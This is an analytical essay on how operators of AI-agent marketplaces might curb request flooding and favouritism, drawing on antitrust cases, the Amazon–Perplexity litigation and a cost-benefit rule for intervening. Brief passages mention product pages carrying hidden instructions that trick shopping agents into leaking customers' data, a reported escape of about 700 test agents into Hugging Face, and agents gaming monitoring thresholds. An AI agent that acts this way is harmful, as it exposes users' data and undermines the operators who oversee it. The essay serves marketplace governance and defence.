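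*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) contrasts sanctions and monitoring, which respond to collusion after it occurs, with market design, which tries to prevent it. One of its examples of market design is having agents submit offers without seeing one another's current offers, as in a sealed-bid auction. Redesign produced some of the strongest effects in the experiments. Garra's third seller lowered prices the most, and Cahyono's repaired channel nearly eliminated the acceptance of faulty work. But these changes have little in common, and no experiment here compares a redesign with enforced public rules in the same market. A freight operator could invite more carriers to a route, but it could not make them price independently as Garra's random seller did.

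None of these experiments tested message fees, speed bumps or batch auctions on AI agents, or tried to stop a flood of quote requests. An operator could start to test this by charging a message fee on randomly chosen freight routes and comparing them with the rest. It would need to record whether quotes moved closer to the cost of completed hauls, and how many honest shippers paid more or left.

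## Limits on operators: conflicts of interest, access duties and appeals

An operator can use fees, delays and suspensions to restrain a harmful agent, but it can also use them against an agent that competes with its own products. A participant whose conduct was permitted can't contest these measures by arguing about what a rule means, as someone accused of breaking a rule could. If the freight operator slows down a shipper's agent, the shipper can't tell from the delay whether the operator did so because the agent floods carriers with requests or because it compares the platform's prices with a rival's.

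### How fees reward tolerance

Many marketplaces earn a share of what participants trade, so they lose money when they drive away a busy participant. Suppose the freight operator takes 3 per cent of each booking, and one shipper that spends $1 million a month on haulage floods carriers with requests. Carriers add 5 per cent to their quotes to cover the wasted work, which costs the other shippers $500,000 a month on top of the $10 million they would otherwise spend. The operator earns $30,000 a month from the flooding shipper and another $15,000 from the higher quotes. If the shipper would leave rather than accept a limit, tolerating it is worth $45,000 a month to the operator, and stops being profitable only once a seventh of the other shippers' business has left.

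A charge per request would discourage flooding, but it creates a conflict of interest if the operator keeps the money. At 50 cents each, 5,600 requests bring in $2,800, compared with a commission of $30 on a $1,000 haul, so the operator would have little reason to want fewer requests. It could avoid this conflict by giving the money to the carriers who prepare the quotes. Polymarket similarly passed on about a fifth to a quarter of its fees.

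### Google as operator and competitor

An operator whose own products trade on its market has a reason to handicap rivals. Google runs an ad server called DFP, which publishers use to manage their ad space, and an exchange called AdX, where advertisers bid for that space. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had unlawfully monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges for display ads on the open web, and had unlawfully tied DFP to AdX. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals*, she wrote in her opinion that AdX had kept its fee at 20 per cent for more than a decade. However, CBS News reported that she found no violation in Google's purchases of the advertising firms DoubleClick and Admeld.

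Google also wrote the auction rules. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) describes dozens of policies that disadvantaged competitors. One of them, "Last Look", let buyers on AdX win by slightly beating the best bid from rival exchanges. Suppose a rival exchange bid $2.00 for 1,000 views and an AdX buyer would have paid up to $3.00. Without knowing the rival's bid, the AdX buyer might have offered $2.50. With Last Look it could win at $2.01, which cost the publisher 49 cents. The rival exchange won only the space that no AdX buyer wanted at that price. An auditor who examined the bidders' conduct would have found nothing wrong, because the distortion came from the operator's own rules.

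In September 2026 Brinkema ordered Google to connect AdX and DFP to Prebid's open-source software and to send live AdX bids to competing ad servers. She refused to require Google to sell AdX or to publish the code that decides DFP's final auction. The Department of Justice (2026) says that the ruling also prohibits Google from favouring itself in bidding, and that Google agreed to disclose how its auctions work. The order is to last six years, with a court-appointed monitor.

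Its details are still in dispute. The two sides filed a joint draft judgment on 2 October, with their competing versions of many passages in square brackets. *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they disagree about deadlines, access to data and the monitor's powers, and that the draft was still unsigned on 6 October. The Justice Department has also left open the possibility of appealing against the refusal to break up the business, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

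Brinkema considered a sale too complex and thought that data sharing and compulsory connections would serve the same purpose. Montoya objects that whenever Google dropped a policy its customers found unfair, it introduced a new one that benefited itself. According to Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, the European Commission has taken a similar view to Montoya's, saying that only a sale of part of Google's services would fix the same conduct.

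The operator of a new agent marketplace can settle this question by choosing not to offer a buying agent of its own, before it has one to sell off. If it does offer one, it can give that agent the same data, delays and charges as everyone else's and let an outsider check. Equal treatment then depends on the outsider noticing each new form of favouritism, so an operator whose participants cannot easily leave would do better not to compete with them at all.

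### When an exchange can be sued

American stock exchanges also combine regulation with business, and the courts have had to separate the two. Nobody can sue an exchange for damages over what it does as a regulator, such as disciplining a member, because the government would otherwise have to do that work. In *DL Capital v. Nasdaq* (2005), a federal appeals court held that this immunity covered Nasdaq's handling of a cancellation of trades, even though the investors who sued alleged fraud.

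In *City of Providence v. BATS* (2017), the same appeals court limited the immunity to an exchange's oversight of others. Providence and other investors claimed that several exchanges had favoured high-speed traders by selling them faster data feeds, space for their computers beside the exchange's own, and complicated order types. The trial judge dismissed the case, partly because he thought the exchanges were immune. The appeals court revived it, reasoning that an exchange selling such products is running its own market as a business. It did not decide whether the investors' claims were true.

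No law makes agent marketplaces regulators, so they have no such immunity, but the distinction is still useful to them. If the freight operator delays every agent that sends more than 50 requests for one load, it is overseeing its market. If it then sells exemptions from the delay, it is running a business, and it earns more by making the delay longer. An operator can reasonably exempt participants for what they contribute, as the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha did for traders who posted large offers, but it should not sell exemptions from a measure it defends as protection.

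### eBay and a locked account

A newer question is whether an operator must admit agents at all. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has banned "buy-for-me agents" and other software that tries to place orders without a person reviewing them, unless eBay gives permission.

eBay's security checks can also catch agents that the ban does not mention. Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants* (2026) tells the story of Alex Wennerberg, a software engineer who was trying out an AI assistant called Instinct in early October. More than 20 new listings appeared on his eBay account in quick succession. eBay removed them, reset his password and locked the account. Its email told him that someone might have got in without his permission.

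eBay had taken him for the victim of a hacker. That was a sensible guess, since a thief with his password could have posted listings just as quickly. If the assistant had identified itself and shown that Wennerberg had authorised it, eBay could have asked him to confirm the listings. But developers have little reason to make their agents identifiable to a site that bans so many of them.

### Amazon against Perplexity

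Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise such products. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity then declined to use an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law.

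In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon customers' accounts. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that it entered them "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. From this, the judges concluded that it is the customer who accesses Amazon's computers, with the tool's help, so Perplexity probably did not break the law. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place,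 as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

The ruling leaves operators some power to exclude AI agents. It concerned a temporary ban, so Amazon can continue the lawsuit. The judges also limited it to the facts before them and set no general principle about AI agents or other kinds of liability, according to Retail Insight Network. The result might be different for an agent that signs in from its provider's servers rather than the customer's computer. Although Amazon was unlikely to win under a hacking law, the court did not order it to admit any agent, so it can still try to block the assistant technically or enforce its terms against customers who use it.

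### The AI AGENT Act

A bill from the American senator Mark Warner would create a duty to admit agents. Warner published a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced it in the Senate on 21 July. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as pending before the Senate's commerce committee. Together with DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026), its account shows how the system would work:

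1. The agent's provider registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency.
2. A user authorises the agent to act within a limited scope, and can revoke that authority.
3. Any platform with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers gives the agent an interface on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory terms".
4. The platform can set reasonable security and privacy standards. If it refuses an agent, it must report its reasons to the FTC, and the provider can appeal.

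In return, agents would owe duties to their users. They would have to follow the user's directions, keep real-time records of what they do and avoid causing the user foreseeable harm. They could not benefit themselves at the user's expense or use personal data for advertising. The same duties would apply to a platform's own assistant. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) gives the example of Alexa, which would have to serve the shopper's interests rather than Amazon's.

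The duties do not cover other people who rely on the platform's prices, and an agent's loyalty to its user can make distortion worse. If quote requests are free, a loyal agent should ask all 200 carriers, even if that saves its user only a few dollars. Under such a law, an operator would have to charge for requests or limit them, because it could not expect agents to hold back to benefit others.

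According to DLA Piper, a platform would break the law if it changed its interface or terms for the purpose of undermining an authorised agent's access. A charge per request falls mainly on agents, since people send few requests, so a provider could claim that the operator introduced it to keep agents out. The operator's best defence would be records from before the change showing how quotes had drifted from the cost of completed hauls.

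Goodman doubts that regulators could enforce the duties to users yet, because nobody can reliably record why an agent acted as it did. She also notes that the FTC, which would decide which agents can register, has become less independent since the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss its commissioners. A freight marketplace would probably be far too small for the bill to cover, and the bill does not address agents like Comet's that work through the customer's own browser.

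### User choice and platform control

Supporters of user-chosen agents argue that platforms already have too much influence over what people buy. Goodman thinks that independent agents could help people find the best deals and get past "dark patterns", designs that push customers into choices they did not intend. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group, filed a brief in the Amazon case. In *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, its lawyer Jake Karr argues that anti-hacking laws should not penalise tools that automate people's access to their own information, partly because journalists and researchers rely on such tools. Amazon also has a conflict of interest in judging shopping assistants, since it has its own and sells advertising that a rival's assistant may ignore.

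Platforms reply that they bear the risks of agent access. Wennerberg's case shows how hard it is to tell an assistant from a thief, and the agent that pulled 881,076 fares from Etihad shows how much work one customer can cause. An agent with access to a customer's account may also see addresses and past orders, and a dishonest seller can hide instructions in a product page that trick the agent into revealing this information.

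Davis Wright Tremaine adds that compulsory access could give attackers more ways in. It cites a July 2026 incident in which about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. No customer had authorised those agents, so the incident is a better argument for checking who an agent works for than for excluding agents that people have chosen.

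All these risks are easier to manage if agents identify themselves. A platform that wants honest identification has to promise not to refuse agents merely because they are agents. Warner's bill combines identification with this protection by giving registered agents a separate access route, where the platform can recognise them and revoke their access if they abuse it.

### What operators owe a suspended participant

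An operator that revokes access may be wrong, as eBay was about Wennerberg. The operator's duties to the participant then depend heavily on the kind of market.

| | American stock exchange | EU platform law | Ordinary terms of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Before discipline, except in emergencies | 30 days before closing a seller's account, with exceptions; none before a suspension | Often none |
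| Reasons | Specific charges and a written decision | The facts and the grounds, in writing | Often a standard message |
| Appeal | A hearing | A free complaints process | Whatever the operator offers |
| Outside decision-maker | The SEC, then a federal court | A mediator or certified dispute body, whose view does not bind the platform; also the courts | A court or private arbitrator |

Stock exchanges offer the strongest protection because outsiders can overturn their decisions. A member has 30 days to ask the SEC for a review, though the penalty stays in force during the review unless the SEC suspends it.

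In the EU, the Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 protects firms that sell to consumers through a platform. The Digital Services Act of 2022 protects users more generally, and under it platforms cannot use software alone to decide their complaints. Both laws exempt small platforms from running a complaints process. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the 2019 regulation, which it considered largely redundant, but keeping the articles on suspensions and complaints in force until the end of 2032.

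The 2019 regulation also requires a platform to list in its terms the grounds on which it may suspend a seller. An operator that wants to suspend sellers for permitted but distorting behaviour therefore has to publish that ground first, for example as "repeated requests far out of proportion to bookings". The regulation would not cover the freight marketplace, where both sides are businesses, but the operator could adopt the same practice voluntarily. Participants would then know roughly what to avoid, and an outside reviewer could judge the operator's decision against the published grounds.

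Terms of service usually give operators wide power to suspend accounts, so a court may find that the operator broke no promise even if it was mistaken. A good explanation of the suspension can then matter more than formal rights. A message that listed the 20 postings and asked whether Wennerberg had authorised them would have let him clear up the mistake with one reply.

The right procedure also depends on how severe the measure is. A hearing before a five-second delay would take far longer than the delay, so an automatic message stating the limit and the measured number of requests is enough. A suspension can cost a carrier its income, so a person should review it quickly and somebody outside the company should be able to reverse it. Agents may flood the appeals process too, since they can easily write thousands of complaints. The operator could allow one appeal per principal for each decision.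 The Digital Services Act instead lets platforms stop handling complaints from people who, after a warning, keep sending obviously unfounded ones.

### Owing both duties at once

Futures exchanges already have a duty to prevent distortion. If a law gave the freight operator the same duty and also required it to admit every registered agent, the two duties could seem to conflict, because suspending the flooding agent to prevent distortion might breach the duty to admit it.

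An operator in that position would lean towards the mistake with the smaller fine. Suppose the fine is $1 million for wrongly excluding an agent and $250,000 for wrongly tolerating one. To minimise its expected fine, the operator should exclude an agent only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that the agent is harmful. If the fines were reversed, the threshold would be 20 per cent, and many honest agents would lose access.

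The conflict mostly disappears if the operator can intervene without excluding anyone. To satisfy both duties, the operator could admit any agent that identifies its principal and meets published security standards, then apply the same limits on conduct to all participants, including people and its own agent. It would exclude an agent only if the agent kept breaking those limits after a warning, and an outsider could review the decision.

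Under this rule, the flooding agent could join the freight marketplace but could not send 5,600 requests for one load. Amazon could refuse Perplexity's assistant until it identified itself, but would then have to admit it. eBay could hold an assistant's twenty-first listing until the seller confirmed it.

Equal limits can still have unequal effects. If the operator charges 50 cents per request, its own agent's payments stay within the company, while a rival's payments are a real expense. This is another reason to pass the money on to carriers. The limit should also apply per principal rather than per provider, because a provider whose agents serve 10,000 shippers will send more requests than one whose agents serve ten.

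The rule is hardest to apply when many agents cause the harm together. Thousands of agents running on the same model may all choose one carrier within a minute, though each sends only one request. The operator has no single agent to warn, and a duty to admit would stop it from turning away later agents just because they use a popular model. It could still delay each request by a random amount. If the carrier still had too few trucks, the operator could allocate them by lottery, giving each shipper the same chance whichever agent it uses.

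## When to intervene: the argument for a duty and a worked rule

Futures exchanges have to prevent distortion because a statute tells them to. No statute says this to the operator of the freight marketplace, so anyone who thinks it should act has to argue from its position in the market. The argument has four claims about the marketplace and one about responsibility:

1. Participants rely on a shared signal when they decide what to do.
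2. No participant gains enough from protecting the signal to do so.
3. Only the operator can see the whole pattern of behaviour and act on it.
4. The operator invites participants to rely on the signal and profits when they do.
5. Whoever invites and profits from reliance, and alone can prevent harm to those who rely, should take reasonable steps to prevent it.

If all five claims are true, the operator should take reasonable steps to keep the signal reliable. The fifth is a fairly ordinary moral principle. It is why people expect a shopkeeper to mop up a customer's spill. Most of the disagreement is about the other four.

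### Relying on prices and relying on rules

A shipper who asks five carriers for quotes uses them to decide whether to book, wait or send the goods by rail. But the shipper whose agent sends 5,600 requests has relied on a rulebook that sets no limit, and may have bought the agent and promised its own customers cheap delivery on that basis. Participants need to know the rules in advance, and an operator that acts against permitted behaviour seems to be making up a rule afterwards.

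American exchanges did this when they chose a cut-off for cancelling trades on the day of the flash crash. They remedied this by publishing the cut-offs in advance. For shares covered by circuit breakers, the new cut-offs were 10 per cent away from the trigger price for shares priced up to $25, 5 per cent for those above $25 and up to $50, and 3 per cent for those above $50. The SEC (2010) said the standards should provide "certainty in advance as to which trades will be broken".

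The objection therefore limits how an operator may act, but it does not excuse the operator from acting. Fining the shipper for last month's requests would be unfair, but the operator can fairly limit next month's, because nobody promised that the request form would always accept unlimited requests. If the damage spreads too quickly for the operator to give a month's notice, it can use a general power, published beforehand, to slow harmful traffic for a few days.

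### Participants who protect the signal themselves

Some participants profit by making a price more accurate. A trader who buys an underpriced contract pushes its price towards its value, and a freight agent that searches widely may find a truck that would otherwise drive home empty. Intervention can deter these useful tactics along with harmful ones, as the Canadian charge on messages apparently did.

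However, such traders profit from finding errors, so they have no reason to remove the cause. A carrier that kept quoting carefully while its rivals sent out old rates would still receive all the requests, and shippers could not easily tell that its quotes were better. The risk of deterring useful behaviour is a good reason to choose remedies carefully, and the decision rule below counts it against intervening.

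Elinor Ostrom's research on how people manage shared resources gives another reason to doubt the second claim. Rules that protect a fishery benefit everyone who uses it, including those who did not help write or enforce them, so standard theory predicts that people will leave that work to others. But in a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom reports that many fishers, irrigators and forest users have written and enforced such rules at their own expense, and that some of their arrangements have lasted for centuries.

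Laboratory experiments she cites suggest when this is likely. Participants overused a shared resource when they decided anonymously and could not communicate, but not when they could talk face to face. An agent marketplace is much closer to the anonymous condition, since most participants are strangers and new agents can arrive overnight. If the 200 carriers agreed among themselves to ration quotes, a competition authority might also suspect a cartel. Carriers and shippers could still help the operator write the limits. One of Ostrom's design principles for lasting institutions is that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.

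### Seeing the pattern without knowing the right price

Each carrier receives 28 requests from the flooding agent and cannot see the other 5,572. Reid and colleagues call this kind of blind spot a population-scale monitoring gap. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that when an agent picks up a harmful strategy from thousands of others, nobody may be able to trace the harm to one person's choices. It treats an operator's choice to allow unmoderated interaction as a design decision, open to the same duty-of-care analysis as a developer's choice to leave out content filters.

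Operators also have powers that participants lack. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) analyses auctions in which AI models compete for users' queries. A single poor model can lower the efficiency that the theory guarantees, and a platform that controls who competes can raise it again by removing weak models. The platform can also set a floor under the winning bid by entering its own model, announcing that model's value for each query and bidding exactly that value. But entering its own model would bring back the conflict of interest that arises when an operator competes on its own market.

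An operator that sees every order may still not know the right price. The freight operator cannot tell what an empty truck near Leeds is worth at four in the afternoon. If a haul costs $1,200 this week, lowering the quote to $1,000 would itself distort the price.

This objection is strong against replacing prices but much weaker against changing how prices form. Polymarket did not need to know the true value of bitcoin to settle its contracts on a 60-second average. The freight operator doesn't need to know a haul's exact cost to see that one booking per 5,600 requests wastes carriers' work. In cases of tacit collusion, where the price level may be the only evidence of harm, the operator should do less. It can keep watching and invite more carriers to the route, but it should leave the quotes alone unless it has good evidence of costs.

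### Whether competition makes a duty unnecessary

An operator that profits from reliable quotes might protect them without any duty to do so, because dissatisfied shippers and carriers can move to a rival. The legal scholar Paul Mahoney similarly argues that competition gives stock exchanges strong incentives to offer the anti-manipulation rules that investors value.

Other research on exchanges is less encouraging. *The Self-Regulation of Commodity Exchanges* argues that an exchange's members are likely to ignore the damage manipulation does to the information in prices, so exchanges will take few precautions against it. *Exchanges* adds that these markets have rarely succeeded in adopting efficient rules that shift a lot of profit from one group to another. A limit on quote requests would shift profit in this way.

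According to *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2020), for example, stock exchanges appear to compete fiercely for trading volume but still keep a significant share of the profits from the race for speed, which leaves them little reason to end it. The published version notes that large established exchanges have not embraced the redesigns that would end the race.

Competition may even reward platforms for tolerating distorting behaviour, since a busy shipper can threaten to leave for a platform without limits. A journalist who quotes a market's price without trading there has no business to take elsewhere. Mahoney's argument is stronger against imposing a legal duty on small platforms whose users can leave easily. Such a platform could instead promise in its terms to protect its signals, and participants could compare platforms' promises.

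### To watch, to warn, to slow or stop, to undo

"Reasonable steps" could mean anything from keeping records to reversing a month of bookings, so it is better to split them into four duties, each requiring more evidence than the one before.

| Duty | In the freight marketplace | Evidence it should require |
|---|---|---|
| To watch | Compare quotes with the cost of completed hauls every week | None against anyone |
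| To warn | Tell a shipper how many requests its agent sends per booking | An unusual pattern and a plausible way for it to do harm |
| To slow or stop | Charge for requests, limit them or suspend the agent | Signs that quotes have got worse and that the agent is a likely cause, with much stronger evidence for a suspension |
| To undo | Cancel bookings, refund charges or correct ratings | Clear evidence of which transactions the distortion changed, and a published power to reverse them |

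An operator has to start monitoring before anything goes wrong, because without records from normal weeks it cannot show later that quotes have drifted. It should send any warning to a person as well as to the agent, since the agent may not pass it on. If the operator also warns carriers, it should describe the pattern without naming the shipper, in case the operator is mistaken.

A restriction should target the conduct that does the harm. *Delegation Rights* (2026) accepts fraud prevention, privacy and the load on a platform's systems as legitimate reasons to restrict automated use, but warns that a ban on all user-authorised agents may simply protect the platform from a new kind of intermediary. The freight operator's evidence concerns the number of requests, so it justifies limiting requests but not banning agents.

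Undoing needs the most evidence because it usually takes something from people who did nothing wrong. Reid and colleagues suggest that a marketplace's terms should name arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods for high-value deals. They add that participants can then contest a deal only at human speed, so a cancellation period has to be long enough for somebody to notice the problem. Correcting a statistic is far easier than reversing a deal, because no delivery has to be recalled.

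### A rule for acting under uncertainty

An operator usually has to decide whether to intervene before it knows if an agent is doing harm. Frank Easterbrook addressed a similar problem in competition law in a 1984 article, which Truth on the Market's *'The Limits of Antitrust' by Frank Easterbrook* summarises. He wanted the legal system to minimise the combined losses from harmful practices that escape condemnation, useful practices that the law condemns or deters, and the expense of running the system.

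Two years later the judge Richard Posner put the first two of these into a formula for preliminary injunctions, orders that a court makes before a trial has settled who is right. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986), he wrote that a court should grant the order only if

*P* × harm to the plaintiff without the order > (1 − *P*) × harm to the defendant with it

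where *P* is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. The court can add harm to third parties on either side. Posner offered the formula as an aid to thinking and warned against treating it as a "quantitative straitjacket".

Adding the cost of the system gives a rule for operators. Let *p* be the probability that the distortion is real and that the conduct in question causes it. Let *B* be the harm that the remedy would avert in that case, *F* the cost of a false positive (an intervention against conduct that was harmless or useful), and *C* the cost of acting, such as staff time. The operator should act if

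*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *F* + *C*

or, equivalently, if *p* is greater than (*F* + *C*) ÷ (*B* + *F*). When several remedies pass, it should choose the one with the largest gap between the two sides.

The result depends on who supplies the estimates. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of Error Cost Analysis*, calls decision theory a neutral tool but argues that antitrust conservatives tilt it by overstating false positives and understating the harm from conduct that escapes enforcement. An operator that earns commission from a shipper that floods the marketplace has a similar temptation to skew its estimates. It should write them down before it decides and show them to whoever reviews the decision.

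Easterbrook leaned towards leniency, partly because he expected markets to erode a monopoly sooner than courts would correct a bad precedent. That argument is much weaker for a limit on requests, because the operator can lift it in a minute.

### The flooding agent and three remedies

The figures in this example are invented. Freight quotes have moved away from the cost of completed hauls since one shipper's agent began sending 5,600 requests per load, but diesel prices also became erratic that week. The operator thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the agent is the cause. If it is, another month of its requests will cost carriers and other shippers $100,000 in wasted quoting and badly matched loads. If it isn't, carriers' software is answering the requests at almost no cost, and the searches help shippers find spare trucks.

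The operator is considering three remedies for the next month:

- **A fee per unanswered quote.** Every shipper pays 50 cents for each quote it does not take up, and the money goes to the carriers. An automatic refusal doesn't count as an answer, or agents would avoid the fee by declining everything.
- **A rate limit.** No shipper can request more than 20 quotes for one load.
- **A suspension.** The flooding shipper cannot use the marketplace.

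The fee averts less harm than the limit because some agents may ignore a cost that their instructions don't mention. Fee payments only move money from shippers to carriers, so the harm from a false positive under the fee is the value of the useful searches that shippers give up. The figures for harm averted already allow for useful searches lost when the agent is the cause.

| | Fee | Rate limit | Suspension |
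|---|---|---|---|
| Harm averted if the agent is the cause (*B*) | $70,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of a false positive (*F*) | $6,000 | $15,000 | $150,000 |
| Cost of acting (*C*) | $5,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| *p* × *B* | $42,000 | $48,000 | $60,000 |
| (1 − *p*) × *F* + *C* | $7,400 | $8,000 | $70,000 |
| Expected net gain | $34,600 | $40,000 | −$10,000 |

The operator should therefore impose the rate limit. The fee would also be better than doing nothing, but the suspension would not, even though the agent is more likely than not to be the cause.

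Changing only the probability changes the verdict:

| Probability that the agent is the cause | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below about 14% | Keep watching |
| About 14% to 32% | Fee |
| About 32% to 92% | Rate limit |
| Above about 92% | Suspension |

A suspension passes the rule once the probability exceeds 64 per cent, but it is not the best choice until 92 per cent. The rate limit already averts $80,000 of the harm, so a suspension would avert only the remaining $20,000, at a much larger risk. An operator that compared suspension only with doing nothing would suspend shippers far too readily.

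The example also shows how accurate the estimates have to be. At a probability of 60 per cent, a false positive under the rate limit could cost more than seven times the estimated $15,000 before doing nothing became the better choice, so rough estimates are good enough for a remedy like that. A smaller error would change the verdict on suspension, which would pass the rule if a false positive cost $120,000 instead of $150,000.

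### How reversibility and delay change the answer

Posner counted only irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later payment could not compensate for. His case involved a manufacturer of surgical staplers that had cut off its distributor. The distributor's threatened loss was irreparable mainly because the manufacturer was insolvent and might never pay damages. The distributor had to post a $5 million bond in case the order turned out to be a mistake.

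In the same way, an operator should reduce both *B* and *F* by whatever it can repair later. It has less reason to act today if it can correct a distorted rating next week, before many people use it. If it can fully reverse a remedy, it has less reason to wait for proof. For example, it could hold the fees for a month before passing them to carriers, and refund them if diesel turns out to be the cause.

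Suspension is costly in the example because a shipper that cannot book trucks may miss deliveries and lose customers for good. Suppose the operator instead suspends only the agent and lets the shipper's staff book by hand. If that cuts the cost of a false positive from $150,000 to $20,000, and nothing else changes, the expected net gain from suspension rises from −$10,000 to $42,000, slightly more than the gain from the rate limit. Suspension is better than the rate limit whenever a false positive costs less than $25,000.

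Waiting for better evidence also costs money. Averaged over 30 days, the rate limit prevents an expected $1,600 of harm a day and loses an expected $200 in searches, for an expected net gain of $1,400 a day. If the operator acts now and the agent proves harmless, it will have wasted $2,000, which is an expected loss of $800. The limit makes up that loss in about 14 hours, so the operator should wait if diesel data will settle the question sooner, and otherwise impose the limit while it waits.

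This calculation would mislead for a full suspension. A suspended shipper may lose its biggest customer on the first day, so shortening the suspension from a month to a day does not reduce the harm from a false positive to a thirtieth.

### Rules and standards

The operator could write its limit as a rule, such as "no more than 20 quote requests per load", or as a standard, such as "no requests out of proportion to genuine need". In *Rules versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by whether their content is decided before people act, as with a rule, or afterwards by an adjudicator, as with a standard. Rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply.

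Rules therefore suit conduct that happens often. If the rule costs $20,000 to research and write, and the standard costs $2,000 plus $30 of staff time for each dispute, the rule is cheaper after 600 disputes. A busy agent marketplace could reach that number quickly. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply when they can easily work out what the law requires. An agent can check a limit of 20 before every request, but two agents might interpret "genuine need" quite differently.

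A limit of 20 quotes will still be wrong for some loads. A shipper sending frozen fish on an unusual route may need 60 quotes to find one suitable truck, and another could get around the limit by listing one load three times. Kaplow treats the level of detail as separate from the choice between rules and standards, so a rule can set a higher limit for refrigerated loads and treat duplicate listings as one load. It remains a rule because shippers can find out their limit in advance.

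An operator should keep a general standard alongside its specific rules, as CME Group does, to cover tactics that nobody has foreseen. To be fair to the first agent that uses a new tactic, the operator could use the standard only to warn or slow that agent, then write a specific rule before punishing anyone.

### Graduated sanctions

Graduated sanctions start small and grow with repetition or harm. Ostrom found them in many lasting institutions. This puzzled her, because economic theory held that a penalty must outweigh the gain from breaking the rule, and in many of the communities she studied the penalty for a first offence was too small to do that.

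Ostrom argues that the first penalty works by showing the offender that others have noticed and reassuring everyone else that they are not alone in obeying. Someone may also have broken the rule by mistake or in an emergency. Ostrom reports a review of 33 studies of her eight design principles, in which 24 gave moderate or strong support and only one was strongly negative. But those studies tested the principles together, in places such as forests and irrigation systems, so they give only indirect support for using graduated sanctions on software.

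An operator would have to adapt the idea. It has to make sure each penalty reaches the principal, who can change the agent's instructions, and attach the record of past penalties to the principal too. The operator should also escalate by elapsed time instead of by the number of breaches. Otherwise, an agent that sends 100 excess requests a second would go from a warning to a suspension before anybody had read the warning. Escalating by one step a day would give a person time to respond.

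A small first penalty also lets every shipper flood the carriers once with little consequence. The freight operator can prevent this by having the request form, from the start, reject any request after the twentieth. The operator would then need penalties only for shippers that evade the limit, for example by listing the same load under several names.

### Public and secret thresholds

American stock exchanges publish the formula for their price bands, so any trader can calculate the price at which trading will stop. In recent advice on AI agents, Reid and colleagues recommend automatic limits and pauses when the agents' combined use of a shared resource becomes too high, but they say the trigger conditions "must be opaque to participants" so that agents cannot game them.

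Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, gives a useful example of when to announce enforcement and when to keep it secret. Suppose speeding is worth $10 to a driver and the fine is $50. If police secretly watch one road in ten, the expected fine is $5 and everyone speeds. If they announce which road they are watching, speeding stops on that road only. But if they secretly watch three roads in ten, the expected fine is $15 and speeding stops on all ten.

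In both cases, drivers know the speed limit. Lazear's argument is about hiding where the police are, so it supports keeping secret which bookings an operator's staff will examine by hand, but not how many requests a shipper may send. Software can count every request, so the operator gains little by hiding that limit.

Hiding a threshold can make an operator's decisions less accurate. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study software that classifies people who may change their behaviour to get a better result, as credit applicants do. They define the "price of opacity" as the extra error that comes from keeping the decision rule secret, and give a condition under which it is positive. Suppose the freight operator wants to give priority to shippers that book at least once in 20 requests. It expects shippers that book less often to send fewer requests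 so that they qualify, so it sets the bar at one in ten. A serious shipper that books once in 15 would also send fewer requests if it knew the bar. If the bar is secret, the shipper doesn't know it needs to, and the software wrongly rejects it.

Secrecy can also be unfair. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes research in which some groups could see more past decisions than others, which led to unfair results. A provider whose agents serve 10,000 shippers would soon work out a secret limit from their combined experience, while a firm with one agent might never work it out.

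The case for secrecy is stronger for an emergency pause triggered by everyone's combined behaviour. If agents know that the marketplace will pause at 10,000 requests a day, the carriers' combined limit, they may rush to send theirs first, as Chinese share traders may have done in 2016. A shipper also doesn't need to know the total to keep to its own limit. The operator could announce that a pause will come between 9,000 and 10,000 requests, have software choose the exact number at random each morning, and let an auditor check afterwards that staff did not change it.

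Price bands and cut-offs for cancelling deals should still be public, because participants need to know whether an order can go through and whether a booking will stand.
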